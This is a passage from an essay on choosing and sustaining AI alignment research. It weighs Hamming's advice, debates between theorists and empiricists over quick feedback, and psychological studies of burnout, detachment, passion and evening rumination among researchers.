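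Chan notes that Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives similar advice to the researchers he mentors. Quick experiments also train judgment. A researcher may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed but wait months to learn whether the question was worth asking, so someone who works only on large questions has very few chances to learn from mistakes.

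A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's latest annual account of his research, applied this kind of criticism to Wentworth himself. Wentworth is looking for a theory of natural abstraction, which would explain why different minds should arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". The reader compared him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and thought he should first study many particular concepts in detail. The reader had not followed the work closely since mid-2024, which weakens the criticism.

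In *The Plan*, Wentworth answers the general argument by saying that feedback helps only if it measures the right thing. Engineers who kept improving the range of gliders would never reach the moon, and he does not think researchers understand alignment well enough to tell whether a change has brought them closer to solving it. Benson-Tilsen likewise warns that people who stick to tidy empirical or mathematical questions are searching where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is.

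Both sides are more moderate than this suggests. Wentworth wants experiments that aid understanding, and compares them to testing beams and columns before building a skyscraper. Chan counts a proof as contact with reality if the theory is precise enough to yield new, nontrivial theorems. He also criticizes researchers who believe only their experimental results and never try to explain them.

They disagree about how much quick tests can reveal about the problem that matters. Chan's case is very strong for claims about how existing AI systems behave, since researchers can check those claims and have little excuse for waiting. It is weaker for questions such as what it means for one agent to help another, because researchers need some answer to that question before they can begin an experiment.

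Even then, researchers can test a theory. Wentworth checks his against ordinary physical systems such as a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only a few quantities, such as total energy, volume and the number of molecules, help predict the gas's behavior. A theory of natural abstraction should identify those quantities. This is a real but lenient test, because physicists already know the answer and a theorist can adjust the theory to match.

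In a December 2024 review of his post, Chan wrote that he would no longer actively recommend it, because AI safety researchers had moved substantially toward empirical work and others had since published the same advice. *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research* adds that some readers may need the opposite of his advice. Now that the field no longer lacks experiments, it could have too few people asking what they are for.

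### Does alignment have an attack?

Hamming called a problem important only if it had a reasonable attack, and alignment may not have one, since the field cannot agree on its basic questions. Two readers discussed this under *Research Hamming Questions*. One quoted Hamming's definition and concluded that alignment as a whole might be an important problem, but that any particular approach to it was too small to qualify. The other replied that the approaches are the attacks. If research on the foundations of agency, or on AI systems that accept correction, does not count as a reasonable attack, this reader argued, then Hamming would not have considered alignment important.

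The first reader broadly agreed but thought Hamming's scheme did not quite apply to preparadigmatic fields. This reader turned to Hamming's stories about courage for ways to find an attack. In one, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted a good method of coding messages but did not know how to design one. He asked instead how well an average random code would perform, and proved that it would be arbitrarily good, so at least one good code had to exist. The reader also suggested trying a task that would be easy for someone who really understood the subject, mainly to learn from the attempt. This is close to MIRI's advice to work on the simplest case that still confuses you.

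The exemption for preparadigmatic fields is too generous, because someone working on antigravity could claim it too. A better defense of working on alignment is that Hamming's test was for scientists choosing among problems in the hope of doing great work. Nobody suffers if physicists leave antigravity alone for a century. If companies build powerful AI systems whether or not anyone knows how to align them, the problem matters even without an attack, and looking for one is worthwhile. This defense doesn't make success more likely, though, and Hamming's warning about Einstein's last decades applies to anyone who looks for too long.

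### Is there time for years of confusion?

In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave a median estimate of 10 to 15 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He would change strategy substantially only when about 18 to 24 months remained, because he thought it would take that long to assemble a solution from whatever people understood by then. Before that point, he expected even partial progress on the basic confusions to be worth far more than anything else he could do. He also expected a workable paradigm within about five years.

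Progress seems to have been slower than he hoped. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he said he had privately estimated that the whole plan would take about eight years, roughly three for the core concepts and five for putting them into practice, though he expected the two to overlap. The 2025 update, four years after the original plan, describes one main mathematical foothold and a "wide open" search for the next.

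He nevertheless intends to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game." If time is short, he says, people will have to hand some of the research to AI systems, but they will still need to understand enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. This argument is strongest for conceptual work. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but someone must still judge whether the theorem captures what people mean by an AI system that is trying to help them. The argument is weaker support for years of immersion, because researchers might learn to make such judgments faster by examining many AI-written proposals than by thinking alone.

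Because Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is so hard, he considers it more important to stop research that makes AI more capable, and he thinks increasing human intelligence is a better investment than working on alignment directly. His advice to dwell in the questions for as long as it takes is for people who have decided to work on alignment anyway.

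## What does constant immersion cost, and can burnout be avoided?

After the 1986 talk, someone in the audience asked Hamming whether personal stress made a difference. He said it did for people who get emotionally involved, and that he had "incipient ulcers" for most of his years at Bell Labs. His health improved a lot after he moved to the Naval Postgraduate School and eased off somewhat. He still said that anyone who wants to be a great scientist has to put up with stress, and that people who prefer a happy life with plenty of recreation can have that instead.

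Hamming also admitted in the talk that he had sometimes neglected his wife because he needed to study, and he said that people have to neglect things if they want to get their work done.

Hamming's ulcers are weak anecdotal evidence, because doctors now attribute most ulcers to a bacterium or to painkillers such as aspirin, and he changed his employer and his workload at the same time. But his answer suggests a problem with his advice. If stress harms people because they are emotionally involved, those who commit themselves as he recommended will be most at risk.

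Burnout is more specific than stress. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), describes it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It has three dimensions: exhaustion, growing mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO does not classify it as a medical condition.

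The second dimension matters most for Hamming's argument, because he thought great work required emotional commitment, and a researcher who has become distant or cynical has lost it. Burnout therefore harms both the person and their research.

### Switching off after work

Psychological detachment means not thinking about work during time off, the opposite of what Hamming recommended for the evenings. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) combined 91 samples with 38,124 employees. People who detached more reported less exhaustion (correlation r = −0.36), less fatigue (−0.42), greater well-being (0.32) and better sleep (0.30). The square of r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 13% for detachment and exhaustion.

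These correlations do not show that switching off prevents exhaustion. People in 15 of the 23 samples on exhaustion answered questions only once. A heavy workload could both exhaust people and keep them thinking about work at night, and Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah found that people with demanding jobs detached less. According to *Longitudinal Profiles of Recovery-Enhancing Processes*, studies that followed people over time have had mixed results. Nearly all the evidence is also self-reported. Only three studies, with 219 participants in total, compared detachment with physical signs of stress such as blood pressure, and on average they found no relationship.

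The results for work itself are less favorable to detachment. People who detached more from work did their core tasks slightly better (r = 0.09) but were slightly less creative (−0.11). The creativity result gives Hamming some support, though it is based on five samples and explains only about 1% of the variation in creativity. *Well Recovered and More Creative?* followed 274 white-collar workers before and after a vacation and also found that detachment went with lower creativity. Yet the same workers felt more creative two weeks after they returned, so a vacation may help for reasons other than detachment.

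### Loving the work and being unable to stop

The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion. In both, people love an activity, give it a lot of time and see it as part of who they are. People with harmonious passion freely choose to do it and can balance it with the rest of their lives. People with obsessive passion feel driven to do it, perhaps because their self-esteem or other people's recognition depends on it, and the activity conflicts with their other commitments.

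*Passion at Work* (Pollack, Ho and colleagues, 2020) combined 106 samples totaling 38,481 people. It also covered other definitions of passion, but the contrast between Vallerand's two kinds was especially sharp. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error, which makes them larger than the raw figures.

| Outcome | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | −0.61 | 0.46 |
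| Positive emotion | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Negative emotion | −0.31 | 0.15 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Hours worked per week | No clear relationship | 0.27 |
| Performance | 0.29 | No clear relationship |

The last two rows fit poorly with Hamming's expectation that extra hours would produce much better work. Obsessive passion went with longer hours and harmonious passion with better performance, but neither went reliably with both. Many of these correlations come from only a handful of studies, though, and people may find it easier to enjoy their work freely when it is going well. The figure of −0.61 also needs caution, because burnout by definition includes distance from one's work, so people who have burned out will report less love for their work whatever caused the burnout.

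*The psychology of passion* (Curran et al., 2015) combined 94 studies and found that obsessive passion was associated with vitality as well as with negative emotion and rumination.

Hamming's account of himself has features of both kinds. He clearly enjoyed research, but he also used his pride to pressure himself. He would promise someone an answer by Tuesday with no idea how to find it, and by Sunday night he was thinking very hard. Before a sabbatical he told all his friends he would finish a book, so he would be ashamed to come back without it. He compared himself to a cornered rat and was surprised how often he did a good job, though he admitted he sometimes failed. He chose these pressures and could presumably have stopped, which may have made them easier to live with than a compulsion.

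### Can people think about a problem all evening without harm?

Weigelt, Gierer and Syrek (2019) note in *My Mind is Working Overtime* that a person with low detachment from work may be reconsidering an interesting question or nervously going over a recent conflict at work. Psychologists use the term affective rumination for intrusive, recurring and distressing thoughts about work. Problem-solving pondering is prolonged thinking about how to solve a work problem, without the distress. Hamming's advice calls for pondering, so research that separates it from rumination is the closest available test of whether people can follow his advice safely.

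Firoozabadi, Uitdewilligen and Zijlstra (2018), in *Should you switch off or stay engaged?*, studied 123 employees in Iran with full-time, mentally demanding jobs in health, education and social services. Participants recorded their thoughts about work every evening for a working week and reported how exhausted they were at the start, after six months and after a year. Exhaustion rose faster in people who had ruminated more (a standardized effect of 0.23). Pondering did not significantly predict a change in exhaustion, and people who pondered more were slightly less exhausted at the start.

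This is some evidence that thinking about research in the evening is safe, but it is weaker than it first appears. The estimated effect of pondering was also to increase later exhaustion (0.13). With so few participants, that could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as that of rumination. In addition, one of the questionnaire's statements about pondering was "During evening, I found solutions to my work-related problems." People who agreed with it were solving problems, so we can learn little from their results about someone who thinks about a problem every night for years without solving it.

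Causation could also run the other way. *Testing cross-lagged relationships between work-related rumination and well-being at work* (2019) followed people for two years and found, in one of its models, that affective rumination predicted greater exhaustion a year later. It also found that exhausted people later pondered less. Pondering may therefore seem harmless partly because people do less of it when they are worn out.

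The two kinds of thinking are also hard to separate. They had a correlation of 0.35 in the study by Firoozabadi and colleagues, and *Antecedents, outcomes and measurement of work related-cognition in non-work time* also found that people who do more of one tend to do more of the other. That paper found that people prone to negative emotions are especially likely to ruminate. Hamming's advice could therefore lead one researcher to ruminate in the evenings much more than another who follows it just as faithfully.

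The evidence on creativity favors pondering. Weigelt and colleagues describe a longitudinal study in which pondering predicted greater creativity at work later and did not impair recovery. Affective rumination predicted poorer recovery and made no difference to creativity. *Switch Off Totally or Switch Off Strategically?* also found that people who pondered more were more creative at work. So Hamming may have been right that thinking about a problem after hours helps, but these studies give no reason to believe that the distress helps.

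Sleep shows a similar pattern. In a diary study that Weigelt and colleagues cite, pondering tended to go with better sleep, and affective rumination went with worse sleep. Hamming's promise of peaceful sleep therefore seems realistic only for a researcher who goes to bed curious rather than worried.

### Why alignment may be harder to bear

None of these studies sampled alignment researchers in particular, so they cannot show how common burnout is in the field. But they suggest which features of the work could turn pondering into rumination.

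Weak feedback is probably the most important. Someone working on the foundations of alignment may spend years without a clear result. Firoozabadi and colleagues warn that continuous thinking about a problem may hamper recovery if it produces no progress. They draw on a theory of stress in which people become tense when they face a difficult task and relax once they solve it. People who expect to fail stay tense, and over time this wears them down. *After-work recovery in hybrid work* gives a similar warning about repetitive, prolonged thinking.

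Other studies suggest how a lack of progress affects people's evenings. In *Off-Work Work-Related Rumination and Psychological Detachment*, a heavy workload left employees feeling less competent, which predicted more affective rumination later. *Unfinished Tasks and Unsettled Minds* found that people who had accomplished less during the day thought about work more in the evening, apparently because they were frustrated. The frustration led to pondering as well as rumination, so unfinished work isn't necessarily harmful.

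Researchers who follow Benson-Tilsen's advice to invent proposals and then break them will fail often. Whether this wears them down may depend on what they count as progress. If they aim to solve alignment, they will fail every week, but a broken proposal is a success if their aim for the week is to learn why it cannot work.

Lack of funding and isolation may add to the strain. Benson-Tilsen writes that the most important problems are hard to explain to others, so people working on them are less likely to get funding, research positions, mentors and collaborators. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah found that employees with more social support at work detached from work more easily (r = 0.21), while control over one's job was barely related to detachment (r = 0.06). If this holds for researchers, the freedom of working independently may not make up for the lack of colleagues.

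High stakes could make it harder to stop. Someone who believes that a failure of alignment could kill everyone may feel guilty about taking an evening off, and that kind of pressure is characteristic of obsessive passion. This is an inference, not a research finding about alignment researchers, and the stakes may give some of them a sense of meaning in their work. But frightening thoughts are probably worse than persistent ones. Old Dominion University's *Can't Stop Thinking About Work?* summarizes William Jimenez and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 150 studies, which found a strong association between burnout and negative thoughts about work, especially when they came with feelings such as worry or annoyance.

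### How much should a researcher sacrifice?

Like Hamming, Benson-Tilsen expects that anyone who wants to help with the hard parts of alignment will probably have to make some sacrifices. But he thinks people often make sacrifices by accident, because they are gritting their teeth to do something difficult and good, when they could have been happier and more productive without them. He advises against committing to more sacrifice than necessary and recommends always leaving "lines of retreat" where possible, for example by spending part of one's time on work that other people find easier to understand and support.

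He also wants people to feel free to refuse. He would rather someone said openly that the commitment was too great than took a loosely related job and tried to believe it addressed the hard parts. He thinks such self-deception is unhealthy and misleads others about which work matters.

Hamming also offered a choice, between being a great scientist and leading a nice life, but he treated stress as part of the first option. The research on rumination fits Benson-Tilsen's view better, since it suggests that distress can be partly separated from hard thinking. Having a way out may reduce the pressure. A researcher who knows they could leave is more likely to feel they have chosen to stay, and free choice distinguishes harmonious from obsessive passion.

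Benson-Tilsen says he offers this advice without evidence or justification, and he does not explain how to recognize a needless sacrifice in advance. Having a way out could also weaken commitment. Hamming made public promises so that he could not comfortably back out, and some people may need that pressure to finish anything difficult. But using a promise to solve alignment in the same way would be dangerous, because it has no end date, unlike a promise to deliver an answer by Tuesday.

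### Does extra work compound?

Hamming argued for accepting these downsides partly because he believed that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest. He had once asked his department head, Hendrik Bode, how the statistician John Tukey could know so much at his age. Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as many years. Hamming concluded that the more people know, the faster they learn. He said that of two people with similar ability, the one who works 10% more will produce more than twice as much.

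A simple calculation shows how much growth this would require. It is only an illustration, because Hamming gave no growth rate. Suppose that a researcher's rate of output grows exponentially, at a pace proportional to effort:

R = R₀ × e^(kEt)

Here R₀ is the starting rate, t is the number of years worked, E is effort (1 for a steady colleague and 1.1 for someone who works 10% harder), and k is how fast output grows at normal effort. After 40 years, the harder worker's rate is e^(0.1 × k × 40), or e^(4k), times the colleague's. For this to equal 2, k must be about 0.173, which is a continuous growth rate of about 17% a year, or 19% compounded annually.

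Growth like this is implausible over a whole career. The steady colleague's output would rise about a thousandfold in 40 years, for example from one paper a year to roughly a thousand. If output instead grew continuously at 3% a year, it would a little more than triple in that time, and working 10% harder would raise final yearly output by only 13%.

If the harder worker burns out and leaves research for good after 20 years, their rate of output will have grown about 45-fold, on the assumptions that make Hamming's claim true. That is only 4% of the rate the steady colleague reaches after 40 years, and their total output is also about 4% of the colleague's. To match the colleague's final rate, the harder worker would have to last 40/1.1 years, or a little over 36, whatever the growth rate. Anyone who leaves more than about three and a half years early therefore loses the advantage of working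 10% harder.

The calculation leaves out how likely extra work is to cause burnout, and people who burn out may recover and return. It also treats an hour of enjoyable thinking and an hour of worry as equal effort. But if Hamming was right that knowledge compounds, a researcher's last years are the most productive, and the faster it compounds, the more they lose by leaving early.
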